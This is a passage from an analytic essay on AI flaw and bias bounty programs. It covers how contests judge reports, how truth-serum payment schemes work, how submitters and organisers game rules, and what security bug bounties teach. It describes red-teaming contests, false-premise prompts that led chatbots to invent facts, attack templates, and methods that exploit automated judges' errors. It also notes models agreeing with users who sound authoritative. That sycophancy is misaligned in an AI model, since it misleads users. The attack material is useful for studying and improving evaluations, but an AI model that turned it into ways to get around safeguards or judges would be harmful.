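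Requiring unanimity suits a contest in which one mistake defeats a model and an attacker whose picture is disqualified can upload another, up to ten a day. But unanimity becomes much harder with more judges. If each judge has an independent 95% chance of being certain about a clear case, three will all be certain 86% of the time, but ten only 60%. The rule would also exclude the reports that a bias bounty most needs to consider, because those require an explanation that identifying a bicycle does not.

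Google DeepMind's red-teaming method, *STAR*, gives the affected group much more control. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) collected 8,360 conversations in which people tried to make a chatbot break a content rule. Two annotators rated whether the chatbot had broken the rule in each conversation, on a four-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely", and explained their ratings. If an attack targeted a demographic group, the annotators normally came from that group. Medical professionals rated medical conversations, and fact-checkers rated those about public affairs. When the two ratings were at least two steps apart, a third annotator with the same kind of background read both explanations and gave another rating.

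Under STAR, only members of the minority would judge the leaving speech, so the group would get all the weight. They would agree that it was harmful. Weidinger and colleagues also had people outside the targeted group rate some conversations, to see how much difference it makes to match raters to the group. Group members saw a violation of the hate speech rule in 50% of cases and outsiders in 41%. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. Group members more often objected to indirect references and positive stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge something offensive the user had said.

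Matching didn't produce consensus; agreement across all annotators was only 0.50 (Krippendorff's alpha). A bounty would also need a different trigger for arbitration. If one annotator said a rule was "probably" broken and the other said it "probably" wasn't, they would disagree about whether to pay, but their ratings would be only one step apart, so the case wouldn't go to an arbitrator.

Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, used judges from the countries concerned. In November 2024 it brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four language models. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), the experts from each country first voted on which biases mattered most there. India's experts added caste, South Korea's added physical appearance, and Vietnam's chose age, partly because attitudes there can be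 biased against the young.

One appointed annotator per country graded the entries in regional languages, and people affiliated with IMDA graded the English ones. Local knowledge helped. In one entry, a model wrote a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners and gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. Someone unfamiliar with Singapore's racial stereotypes could easily miss the pattern.

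| | English | Regional languages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 829 | 1,380 | 2,209 |
| Accepted | 408 | 927 | 1,335 |
| Rejected | 408 | 449 | 857 |
| Disputed | 13 | 4 | 17 |
| Share accepted | 49% | 67% | 60% |

IMDA sees the higher acceptance rate in regional languages as a sign that the models' safeguards are weaker in those languages, though it acknowledges that participants' language skills played a part. But different people also judged the two sets. With only one annotator per country, we can't tell whether the higher rate reflects weaker safeguards or more lenient judging. The small number of disputes doesn't prove that the judging was reliable either, since no country had a second annotator who could disagree.

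IMDA and its partner Humane Intelligence had the final say if annotators disputed a score. IMDA found annotation the hardest part of the project and would have liked several annotators for each regional language. The annotators had half a day of training but still struggled to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful". In one borderline case, a man from the Indian state of Bihar wanted help finding a partner, and the model suggested looking in cities in Bihar. A participant reported this as regional bias, but IMDA thought penalising the model might be unfair because many people in India look for a partner from their own region.

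For its next contest, IMDA chose a task that hardly needed judges. Over 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps, and an entry succeeded if it obtained a hidden piece of text, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). This test works well for data leaks, but it can't be applied to the conversation about three prisoners, which has no hidden text to find.

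### Paying raters to be honest

Any voting rule works only if raters report what they really think. An organiser can't check their reports against a correct answer, because there isn't one. Paying raters for agreeing with each other discourages them from sharing what only they know. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of someone who recognises a photo of an Iberian lynx. If she earns money only when her label matches a stranger's, she does better to write just "lynx". Under the same payment rule, a rater who spots a subtle insult and expects others to miss it does better to say that the output is harmless.

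Peer prediction pays a rater for how well her answer predicts someone else's. Suppose raters see harm in 20% of outputs overall. When one rater sees harm, a second does so 60% of the time, and when the first sees none, the second sees harm 10% of the time. If the first rater answers "harmful", the organiser forecasts a 60% chance that the second will say the same. If she answers "not harmful", the forecast is 10%. Her score is 1 minus the squared error of the forecast. These are her expected scores if the second rater is honest:

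| What she really thinks | If she says "harmful" | If she says "not harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| It is harmful | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| It is not harmful | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Honesty pays more in both rows, even though a rater who sees harm and says so will often disagree with her partner. But honesty isn't the only stable strategy, and *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) warns that dishonest ones may pay better. In this example, honest raters average 0.88. If everyone always says "not harmful" without reading anything, they each score 0.99, and no rater gains by switching to honesty alone.

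*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) showed that this problem is unavoidable whenever raters can coordinate on something easy to observe. In a bounty, they might just check whether an output contains a swear word. The paper also found that spot checks give stronger guarantees. The organiser compares a random selection of ratings with those of a trusted evaluator and pays a flat fee for the rest, but it first has to decide which evaluator to trust.

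The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks each rater for an opinion and for a prediction of how many others will share it. It rewards accurate predictions, and it also rewards opinions that turn out to be more common than people predicted. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) gives the example of an answer that 50% of people choose when the average prediction was 25%. The second reward is

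ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. Suppose all ten raters of the leaving speech predicted that 25% would see harm. In fact 40% did, so those four each earn ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. The six who saw no harm earn ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. The minority does better than the majority, which could never happen under payment for agreement.

Honesty is the best strategy because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who sees harm will usually expect more people to see it than someone who sees none would. She therefore thinks the group's average prediction of how many see harm is too low, and that her true opinion is the one most likely to be surprisingly common.

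The proof needs a large group, and ten raters are too few. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) explains that the proof also assumes everyone starts with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed. That seems unlikely when an organiser has chosen raters for their different experiences. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes Prelec's point that the incentive also weakens when people give the same answer for different reasons. Two raters might both call the leaving speech harmless, one because she sees no stereotype and the other because she sees one but thinks only threats count as harm.

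Researchers have recently applied these methods to AI models. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* uses the truth serum as a training reward. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), a model's answer earns points if seeing it helps another model predict a third model's answer. If seeing the first answer raises the probability assigned to the third model's answer from 20% to 60%, the gain is ln(0.60/0.20), or about 1.1. An organiser could try this on a panel of automated judges, but models that share a blind spot can predict each other's answers very well even when those answers are wrong.

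For human raters, the evidence is limited. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods and concluded that nobody should yet adopt them in science, policy or business, mainly because people don't understand how their answers affect their pay. A simpler method produced one of the more promising results. In an experiment with 1,284 people, those who were paid more for coming close to skilled forecasters' predictions were significantly more accurate than those who weren't offered that incentive.

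Even a perfect truth serum couldn't choose between definitions. If half the raters think harm includes insults and half think it means only threats, the method can pay all of them to say so honestly, but the panel will still be split. The organiser also can't treat the surprisingly common answer as the verdict, because which answer that is depends partly on what the raters expect of each other. If the ten raters had predicted that 50% would see harm, the same four votes would have been surprisingly uncommon, and the verdict would have changed although the speech and the raters' opinions of it were the same.

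### Reasons, appeals and precedents

Written reasons can reveal which disagreements a clearer rule would settle. In STAR, annotators disagreed about whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rules, and whether to blame the chatbot or the attacker who tricked it into a harmful answer. One sentence in the instructions could settle either question. According to Weidinger and colleagues, the arbitrators typically weighed both annotators' arguments and then gave their own. A submitter who receives such reasons can also tell whether to collect more data, appeal or give up.

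Appeals work best when both sides can use them. In Gray Swan's contest, participants didn't appeal against mistakes that favoured them. Brown and colleagues planned to notify the creators of a defeated model, who could then challenge the picture that defeated it. The review board would either ask more people to label the picture or decide for itself. It could overrule the original checkers only in exceptional circumstances, and would have to explain why publicly. Before awarding the main prize to an undefeated model, the board would re-examine every picture that the checkers had rejected.

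The developer has a natural reason to contest mistaken payments, but it has the resources to file far more appeals than a submitter can. The organiser could limit each side to one appeal per report and send it to people who took no part in the first decision. The organiser could also review a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed, which would catch errors that neither side wanted to challenge.

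Publishing decisions turns them into precedents. Once a panel has ruled that fiction counts as a flaw if it presents a stereotype as true, later submitters know what to look for, and the panel has to explain any departure from that ruling. Gordon and colleagues mention Facebook's Oversight Board, which sets precedents for the company's decisions about posts. Brown and colleagues intended to release every picture with each checker's answer. A bias bounty can't always publish this much, because a report could reveal a submitter's sexuality or religion. In those cases, the panel could publish the ruling, the reasons and a paraphrase of the output.

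### Changing the rules during a contest

Organisers sometimes learn from a ruling that a rule is bad and want to change it while reports are waiting. The DEF CON panel raised its standard after the first day, and GSMA's rules allow changes at any time without notice. Organisers need some freedom to correct mistakes, but submitters decide how to spend their time based on the published rules.

The fairest default is to judge each report by the rules in force when the submitter filed it. Suppose a program pays $50 for any single harmful output, and 40 valid reports are waiting when the organiser decides to require a pattern of failures. Honouring the old rule would cost $2,000. Applying the new one would save that money by refusing to pay for work already done. If the organiser can't afford to keep paying under the old rule, it can stop accepting new reports while it writes a better rule.

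A change that makes the rules more generous should usually cover earlier reports too. Otherwise someone could lose a payment by reporting a flaw a day too early. It can be hard to tell a clarification from a change. If the rules never mentioned fiction and the panel decides that it doesn't count, the organiser may call this an interpretation, but a submitter who has spent a week on fictional examples will see it as a change. When both readings were reasonable, the organiser should accept the submitter's, because the organiser wrote the ambiguous rule.

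If a program pays a fixed amount per report and its rules change, it can judge each report under whichever version is more generous. This doesn't work in a contest with a single first prize, because a rule that helps one entrant hurts another. The organiser could instead finish the current round under the old rules and start the new ones in the next round. If the old rules are too flawed for that, the organiser could rescore every entry under the new ones, give all entrants time to revise their work, and pay something to those whose entries no longer qualify.

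## How do submitters and organisers game these programs?

Once an organiser publishes the criteria for payment, submitters know what they can leave out of their reports. For example, someone who only has to show one harmful output needn't mention that the previous 499 were harmless. Organisers can game a program too, since they choose the system and write the rules. People can do most of this without lying, and sometimes without noticing. Some of these tactics have appeared in real contests, while others are still predictions, perhaps because few flaw bounties have paid enough to attract determined cheats.

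### Reporting only the failures

Submitters can ask a chatbot the same question many times and submit a rare harmful answer as if it were typical. If the chatbot gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, a person who asks once will probably get a safe one, but a person who asks 500 times has a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99^500) of getting at least one harmful answer.

Researchers have published misleading comparisons of this kind. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) discuss a study in which a new attack on a model's safeguards succeeded for 89% of requests and an older one for 31%. The study counted the best of 392 answers to each request for the new attack, but only a single answer for the older one. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance of success per try becomes 98% overall. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unaltered requests to a related model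 50 times each, with settings that made its answers more varied, and got at least one apparent success for 83% of the requests.

Red teaming can be used as an existence proof or as a measurement. One bad answer in 500 proves that the model can produce such an answer, which is enough to show a violation if the rule allows no exceptions, but it doesn't show that the model fails often.

Testing many groups of people causes the same problem. If a model treats 100 subgroups identically and someone tests each at the usual 5% level, the model will seem biased for or against about five of them by chance. A participant raises a similar worry in *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a post for CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. If a model card promises that a model refuses 95% of toxic questions, should the developer change the card when someone finds a refusal rate of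 90% for questions about left-handed people? If the true rate is 95% for everyone, a submitter who tests 50 groups with 100 questions each should expect to find a rate of 90% or lower for one or two groups.

An organiser has four main defences.

| Countermeasure | How it helps | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full logging | Adjudicators can see how many attempts came before the failure | Misses attempts made elsewhere, and logs may contain private information |
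| Fresh replication | Most chance findings disappear on new data | New data can be expensive, and a hosted model may have changed |
| Declared hypotheses | Submitters name the group, metric and sample size before the test that counts | Slows reporting, and shuts out rare failures that nobody can produce on demand |
| Correction for multiple tests | The more tests someone runs, the stronger the evidence has to be | Real gaps take more data to detect |

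The 2024 DEF CON contest logged every prompt, but an organiser can do this only if they control all access to the model. In OpenAI's Kaggle contest, anyone could download gpt-oss-20b and search for failures in private.

The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05% for 100 subgroups. A submitter would then need about 2.4 times as much data to have the same 80% chance of detecting a real gap. The correction also relies on submitters to report how many tests they ran. Even if everyone reports honestly, the organiser will still receive about five false reports when 100 people each test one subgroup.

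Replication also deals with that case. If the organiser retests the five false findings on new data at the 5% level, there is a 23% chance that at least one survives. Correcting for only the five retests, not all 100 tests, lowers this to about 5%. The data have to be new because a holdout set becomes less reliable with repeated use.

The most practical rule is probably to let submitters explore however they like, then have them declare one claim and test it on fresh inputs. The DEF CON panel did something similar with the report on legal advice. The submitter had eight prompts that reliably produced false information, and the panel asked for 20. The submitter chose the other 12, so this was weaker than an independent test, but it was harder to pass by luck than a test with only eight prompts.

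### Choosing a convenient metric

*Fairness Hacking* (2023) distinguishes two ways of manipulating a fairness test. One is p-hacking within a single metric, which means running tests until one gives the desired result. The usual corrections for p-hacking work against this. The other is switching between metrics.

Statistical corrections don't prevent switching between metrics, because the differences are real. In the hiring company's data, the gap between men and women was 27.5 percentage points in selection rates, 8 points in miss rates and zero in positive predictive value. Even if a sample of a million applications confirmed those figures, a submitter could still report the gap in selection rates and the company could still advertise the equal predictive values. *Fairness Hacking* is mainly about people who choose metrics to hide unfairness. It shows that this works on real datasets, but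 not that any bounty submitter has chosen a metric to make a system look unfair and win money.

Naming the metric in advance stops both sides from switching metrics later, but it also excludes harms that the metric doesn't capture. To allow reports of those harms, organisers could instead require each report to give results for a fixed list of metrics and explain why the failed metric matters for the system. Submitters would have more work, and adjudicators would still have to judge the explanation, but adjudicators would also see results that the submitter might otherwise have left out.

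### Turning one failure into many reports

This tactic is well documented. At DEF CON in 2024, participants mass-produced single-prompt reports once each could earn $50.

One defence is to count each success only once. Gray Swan ranked the entrants in its 2025 contest by number of unique breaks and then by speed. Five people tied at the top with 924 breaks each, so speed decided their order. But a participant could still collect many unique breaks from a single idea. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes one attack template in which only the harmful task needed changing. The template produced violations for 58% of the behaviours tested on one Google model.

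The contest's researchers found such families of attacks by using software to measure how similar the successful prompts were. An organiser could group reports the same way before paying. However, two prompts with similar wording may exploit different weaknesses, and someone who knows about the check can reword a duplicate.

A stricter approach is to penalise duplicates. In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, teams built AI systems to find and repair software vulnerabilities. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), teams lost points if they submitted several patches for the same underlying cause. The total score for each challenge was also multiplied by an accuracy factor, so wrong submissions reduced the points a team got for correct ones.

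Penalties suit software patches, because the organisers can test whether a patch works. They are riskier in a bias bounty, where an adjudicator may penalise a submitter for having a different idea of harm. Penalties would also discourage newcomers more than professionals. A gentler rule is to pay once for each cause and add a bonus for showing how widely the failure spreads. Adjudicators would still have to decide what counts as one cause, which is difficult when the only repair is to retrain the whole model.

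### Supplying the falsehood

The best record of how people interpret loose rules comes from DEF CON in August 2023. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tried to make eight language models fail at 21 challenges in 50-minute sessions. Those models are obsolete, but an organiser could easily write the same rules today.

ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses* gives success rates from the organisers' transparency report, published in 2024.

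| What the participant had to get from the model | Share of submissions accepted |
|---|---|
| Incorrect mathematics | 76% |
| A made-up place presented as real | 61% |
| False information about US law | 45% |
| Inconsistent answers caused by overcorrecting for a minority group | 40% |
| A claim that some group of people is less valuable | 24% |
| Excuses for human rights violations | 20% |

The organisers' slides, titled *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 17,469 conversations, 6,384 submissions and 2,702 acceptances. The overall success rate was therefore 42% of submissions (the slides say 45%) or 15.5% of conversations. *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (Axios, 2024) used the second figure. Neither figure is the models' error rate, because participants submitted only conversations that they thought had succeeded.

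Participants did best when they started from a false premise. One asked how Qatar being the biggest iron producer affected the world economy, and the chatbot wrote about the country's "large reserves of high-quality iron ore", though Qatar is not a significant producer. Another asked for Florida's GDP in 2500 and got an answer. A third asked a chatbot to play a politician and persuade the public that the 2008 economic crisis had happened in 2005. The speech fits the wording of the economic misinformation challenge, which asked for a false economic fact that could influence public opinion, even though the falsehood came from the user.

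Before the contest, Rumman Chowdhury, who oversaw the design of the challenges, said the designers didn't want people merely to trick the models unless a challenge called for it. The Irish Times' *When hackers descended to test AI* (2023) reports her example of an unwanted prompt, which told the model to act like a Nazi and then say something about Black people. But the transparency report treats false premises as an important finding. According to the summary reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), users who sounded authoritative could get a model to agree with them even when they were wrong, and users may do this by accident.

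The legal-advice report also used false premises. Its prompt asked OLMo to summarise a Nevada "AI Sanitation Bill" that didn't exist, and OLMo supplied a bill number and described the contents. The report deserved a reward because a lawyer with a mistaken reference could get the same answer and rely on it.

A program could therefore pay when an ordinary user might make the mistake and the model adds a falsehood of its own. The Qatar answer and the Nevada bill would qualify, but the politician's speech wouldn't. Submitters could also ask a neutral version of the question, to show whether the model lacks the fact or has it but fails to correct the user. The drawback is that adjudicators have to decide which mistakes are plausible. The rule also excludes propaganda written to order, so organisers worried about that need a separate category for it.

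### Satisfying the judge instead of finding harm

Submitters can profit from repeated attempts when the judge is automated, even if the model does nothing wrong. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, a submitter who makes 500 attempts has a 99.3% chance of getting at least one answer flagged.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* describes two ways in which attack methods exploit judges' errors. Some methods make many attempts, up to 10,000 per request in one case, and so collect the judge's false alarms along with any real failures. Others use the judge's verdicts to guide the search, which can lead them towards outputs the judge misclassifies. None of the methods in the study was designed to fool judges, but many owed part of their reported success to judges' mistakes. In live contests, as opposed to research, the clearest evidence is from Gray Swan, where entries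 such as the repeated French word met the written criteria without showing the intended failure.

Judges' errors also affect which model people choose to attack. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that each fail half the time and a judge that classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. The measured failure rates are 60% for the first model and 46% for the second, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each. A submitter paid per success would attack the first model, though it is no less safe than the second.

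Sometimes the request itself is harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 requests whose answers were supposed to break AI companies' policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they thought answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would clearly be acceptable. A bounty can prevent this by making submitters quote the rule that the output breaks.

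The most reliable defence is for a person to check every flagged output before the organiser pays. At the error rate in the *A Coin Flip for Safety* audit, reviewers would read nearly five flagged outputs for each harmful one. Hiding the verdict until the end of a round makes the judge harder to exploit, but honest participants can't tell whether they are making progress. The audit also produced a set of requests that judges handle more consistently. Accepting reports only on similar requests would reduce mistakes, but might exclude subtle harms such as propaganda, which are among the best reasons for asking outsiders to look.

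### Using several accounts

Cody Ho, a Stanford student, entered the 2023 contest five times and took two of the top three places, as cody3 and cody2, according to a *New York Times* report reprinted in The Irish Times. At 50 minutes a session, that could have given him more than four hours, against 50 minutes for someone who entered once.

None of the accounts suggests that he broke a rule or tried to deceive anyone. He left before the results and learned from a reporter that he had two of the top scores. The organisers' final table lists only one of his handles, cody3, with 510 points, and a different person in third place. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* confirms that the three graphics cards, each worth about $4,500, went to three people. So he didn't win an extra prize with the second handle, though the additional practice may have helped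 his score with the first.

With larger prizes, people could use extra accounts to get round daily limits, return after a ban or collect a flat fee several times, though these are predictions. A simple remedy is for the organiser to let people use pseudonyms during the contest, verify identities only when it pays, and count one session or a fixed total time per person. Even a check at payment may deter someone whose report reveals their sexuality or criticises their employer, so a trusted third party could hold the names.

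Some hacking contests also check that winners did their own work. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reports that prize-eligible teams had to explain their solutions in writing, and that the organisers interviewed the top teams about the hardest problems. The organisers looked more closely at suspiciously fast solutions but didn't ban teams for speed alone. Interviews take staff time, so they suit a few large prizes better than hundreds of small ones.

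### Threats and hasty reports

Kucenko and colleagues summarise further predictions by the AI scientist Lance Eliot. Submitters might threaten a company with bad publicity to get more money, or use the access they receive to prepare a cyberattack. Very large rewards could also attract people who investigate superficially and submit false reports, a risk that has grown now that AI can write the reports.

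Fixed bounties and a fixed publication date would leave a blackmailer less to bargain over. But the company could not pay more for an exceptional finding, and might have to let the submitter publish before it had repaired the flaw.

### When the organiser plays safe

Twitter's 2021 contest is the main example of an organiser accused of choosing a harmless target. AlgorithmWatch complained that the cropping algorithm was relatively unimportant. The Algorithmic Justice League argued that testing it carried little risk because its bias was already public, Twitter had begun withdrawing it, and the open code left the company no trade secrets to protect.

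The researcher Paola Lopez made a broader criticism in a 2023 article, which Kucenko and colleagues summarise. Lopez argued that the contest let Twitter claim transparency without giving meaningful access, because participants could put in images and get back scores, heat maps and crops, but couldn't see why the model made its choices. Twitter also received a lot of work from people it didn't pay, about 25 of them by AlgorithmWatch's count. Lopez saw the contest as a form of "counter-resistance", which strengthened Twitter's position in a debate its critics had started.

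Kucenko and colleagues classify the access as "open box" because participants received the model and its code. Both descriptions are reasonable. Kulynych needed only the model's scores to win, but those scores didn't show why it rated some faces higher than others.

Kulynych told The Next Web that harm often comes from a system's design, which is a limit on bounties that better access wouldn't remove. He said an algorithm that spreads clickbait to keep people's attention may have no "bug" that its owner wants to fix. If a program defines a flaw as behaviour outside the developer's intent, that algorithm has no flaw. Kulynych also warned against treating every ethical concern about algorithms as a form of bias.

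The best reply to these critics is that even a limited contest can find harms its organiser didn't know about. Entrants in Twitter's contest found biases that the company's own researchers had missed. Sven Cattell, who helped organise the DEF CON contests, says in Fortune's *AI security risks are in the spotlight* (2025) that a small team at Microsoft, Stanford or a government agency will always miss some use or edge case. Carly Kind, then director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Tech Monitor that bounties should be one of several tools, along with audits and impact assessments.

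I find that reply convincing as a defence of holding the contest, but not of the choice of target.

The organiser could publish a list of its systems, with the number of people each affects, and explain why it chose the one in the bounty. But important systems often handle personal data, so opening them safely costs more.

An organiser can also narrow the definition of a flaw to avoid paying. Outsiders can rarely prove this, because a sensible correction can look the same as a cynical one. The DEF CON panel had a good reason to stop paying $50 for jailbreaks, but a company that wanted to save money could have announced the same change. If a company hands over the prize money in advance, it saves nothing by narrowing the definition, but it might commit less money and would still have a reason to avoid embarrassing findings.

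Organisers can run a contest to improve their reputation. A few participants in the 2023 DEF CON event called it essentially a photo op, though they added that involving the industry would help keep the technology secure and transparent. One volunteer said the contest showed that some companies were further along than others in making their models behave responsibly. But participants weren't told whose models they were testing, and OODA Loop notes that the dataset didn't label answers by company. The developers got public credit for taking part without readers of the data being able to tell whose model had done worst.

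Andrew Cormack of Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities, told Tech Monitor that organisers should be open about what they can change after a contest and how long it will take. Publishing those commitments beforehand would make it easier to spot a contest held only for publicity. Naming the models would help too, but some companies might then refuse to enter theirs.

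## What do security bug bounties teach about rewards and bad reports?

Few AI flaw bounties have run long enough to attract many bad reports, but security bounties have, and their organisers have tried most of the obvious remedies. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, report that Bugcrowd marked 34.5% of submissions to its public programs as invalid between January 2013 and June 2015. HackerOne put its share at 54% before it began to tackle the problem in 2015. Some of these reports were spam or out of scope, and others described problems that didn't exist or had no effect on security.

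### Why bad reports pay

Suppose a program pays a reward R for each accepted report, a report costs c to prepare, and the submitter has a chance q of acceptance. Submitting is profitable on average when qR is greater than c. If the reward is $500 and a report written by a language model costs $1, the submitter breaks even with a 0.2% chance of acceptance, or one accepted report in 500.

The organiser could ask for a $20 deposit and keep it if the report fails. Filing is then profitable only if qR exceeds c plus the expected loss of the deposit, (1 − q) × $20. For the $1 report, the break-even chance rises from 0.2% to about 4%, which would deter most guesses, but careful people have to pay the deposit too.

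| Type of report | Cost | Chance of acceptance | Expected profit | Expected profit with deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess, filed in bulk | $1 | 1% | $4 | −$15.80 |
| Good machine-written report | $1 | 15% | $74 | $57 |
| Careful report, vague definition | $200 | 40% | $0 | −$12 |
| Careful report, clear definition | $200 | 80% | $200 | $196 |

A deposit meant to deter spam costs honest submitters more when the definition of a flaw is vague. The submitter who did $200 of work under a vague definition broke even without the deposit and now expects to lose $12. She may face a 60% chance of rejection even if she made no mistakes, because she can't predict how the judges will read a phrase like "unfair treatment". If a clearer definition raised her chance of acceptance to 80%, the deposit would cost her only $4 on average.

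An organiser can reduce this cost by keeping the deposit only when a report is unsound, meaning its evidence is invented or its results don't reproduce. A submitter who loses an argument about the definition of a flaw would get her $20 back. If she has a 5% chance of filing something unsound by accident, the deposit costs her $1 on average. Someone who files guesses in bulk would still lose nearly every deposit.

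Charging people to submit reports has never become common in security. Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a free tool for transferring data that has perhaps thirty billion installations. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) rejects a fee because international payments and refunds would create work, and because it would keep out some people with real findings. He preferred to stop paying rewards.

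### When checking isn't worth the trouble

Laszka and colleagues built a mathematical model of why hackers send in reports they haven't checked. A hacker who spends time t searching finds D(t) possible vulnerabilities, of which a share Φ are real. She can spend further time v on checking, which tells her whether I(v) of them are real or false. She reports the ones she has confirmed and all the ones she hasn't checked, so the number of invalid reports is

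(1 − Φ) × (D(t) − I(v))

If the bounty is b and each hour of her time is worth W, her profit is

b × Φ × D(t) − W × (t + v)

Checking reports before submitting them only reduces a bug hunter's profit. It doesn't increase the number of real vulnerabilities she reports, and she loses nothing when the organiser rejects a report, so her best choice is never to check. That leaves the work to the organiser's staff, who have to read every report.

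Laszka and colleagues compared three remedies in a numerical example where 20% of discoveries were real and a valid report was worth ten times its processing cost. The table shows how much each remedy could improve the organiser's net benefit, which is the value of valid reports minus bounties and processing costs.

| Rule | All hackers equally good at checking | Some hackers worse at checking |
|---|---|---|
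| Accept reports only from people with a minimum share of valid ones | 70% | 31% |
| Limit how many reports each person can file | 55% | 13% |
| Deduct money for each invalid report | 69% | 52% |

The deduction worked best when hackers varied in skill, because each could check as much as suited her ability, whereas a minimum share holds everyone to the same standard. Limits on the number of reports were easy to set badly, which left the organiser worse off than having no rule. When bounties were low, even the deduction and the minimum share could drive hackers away.

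These percentages depend on formulas the researchers chose, so they are useful for identifying fragile rules but not for forecasting. They are at least consistent with HackerOne's report that the share of invalid reports fell to around 25% after it introduced accuracy requirements and rate limits.

The model assumes that a hacker can find out whether her discovery is real by spending enough time on it, but with a contested flaw she often can't. The submitter in the hiring example could recheck her figures for a month without learning whether the company would call an 8-point gap unfair. A deduction would then, like the deposit, lower her expected payment without improving her report, and she would search less.

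### Reputation and private programs

Many security programs now use a submitter's record to decide how much attention a report gets. GitHub (2026) reorganised its bounty in July because of a growing queue of reports. Its public program now requires a minimum score on HackerOne's measure of past accuracy. People who haven't reached that score can make up to four submissions to establish a record. GitHub also created a permanent invitation-only program with much higher rewards.

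| Severity | Public reward | Invitation-only reward | Findings needed for an invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 |

Someone who qualifies with seven low-severity findings will have earned $1,750 at the public rates, and will then earn four times as much for similar findings. GitHub wants people to earn more by submitting better reports rather than more reports. It applied the new rates only to reports filed from 27 July and kept the old rates for the backlog.

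Accuracy scores work less well when the judges disagree about what counts as a flaw. Suppose one person reports leaks of private data, and the judges accept 80% of her reports. Another reports insults to a small minority, and the judges accept only 40% because few of them recognise the insults. A rule requiring 50% accuracy would exclude the second person, although she points out things the judges wouldn't notice themselves.

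A fairer score would count only unsound reports against a submitter. Security programs already record more than two outcomes. By Stenberg's count, curl received 520 reports in six years. Of these, 78 were confirmed vulnerabilities, 104 were useful reports of bugs that weren't vulnerabilities, and 11 had been labelled "AI slop" by the team. A pass-or-fail score would treat the 104 useful reports the same as the 11 labelled slop.

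Reputation also depends on people keeping the same account. According to LWN, a news site covering free software, Stenberg first asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also tried bans, but anyone he banned could open a new account the next day. GitHub's allowance has the same weakness, since ten new accounts could file forty reports.

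Private programs avoid much of this by admitting only people the organiser has chosen, and some AI companies already use them for their safety bounties. However, fewer people then look for flaws. Laszka and colleagues cite an experiment in which 30 people reviewed a small web application containing seven vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, but a random half of the group would together have found them all about 95% of the time. A flaw bounty probably needs a variety of participants even more, because people differ in the harms they notice as well as in their skills.

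GitHub keeps its public program partly as a route into its private one, where invited researchers earn about four times as much for the same finding. That suits professional hackers, who expect to file many reports. But a wheelchair user who notices that a hiring model penalises a gap in her employment may only file one, and she would be paid the lower rate. A flaw bounty could instead pay everyone equally and offer trusted submitters faster replies.

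### When two reports show the same failure

Security programs usually pay only the first person to report a vulnerability. This stops the organiser paying several times for one patch and encourages people to report quickly, but a valid report can earn nothing. If five people find the same vulnerability at about the same time, and each report has an 80% chance of being valid, each person has a 16% chance of being paid. With a $500 reward, the expected payment is $80, so anyone whose work would cost $200 can expect to lose money and is tempted to file before checking.

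AI tools probably make duplicate reports more common, since many people can run similar models on the same code. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg describes getting duplicates so detailed that he doubts people could have written them unaided.

The organiser can often test whether two reports of software bugs are duplicates. Suppose one report shows that a very long file name crashes a program, and another shows that a very long web address does too. Both inputs go to a function that copies text without checking its length. A programmer adds the check and tries both inputs again. If neither crashes the program, the two reports shared a cause, and it makes sense to pay once.

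Prompts are harder to compare. Suppose one person shows that a chatbot advises women to ask for lower salaries than equally qualified men. Another, prompting in Spanish, shows that it suggests lower salaries to people with foreign-sounding names. The model may be copying pay gaps from its training data in both cases, or the two failures may be unrelated. Retraining the model wouldn't prove either explanation. Both gaps could close without a shared cause, because retraining changes many things at once, and only one could close despite a shared cause if the new training covered only some wordings.

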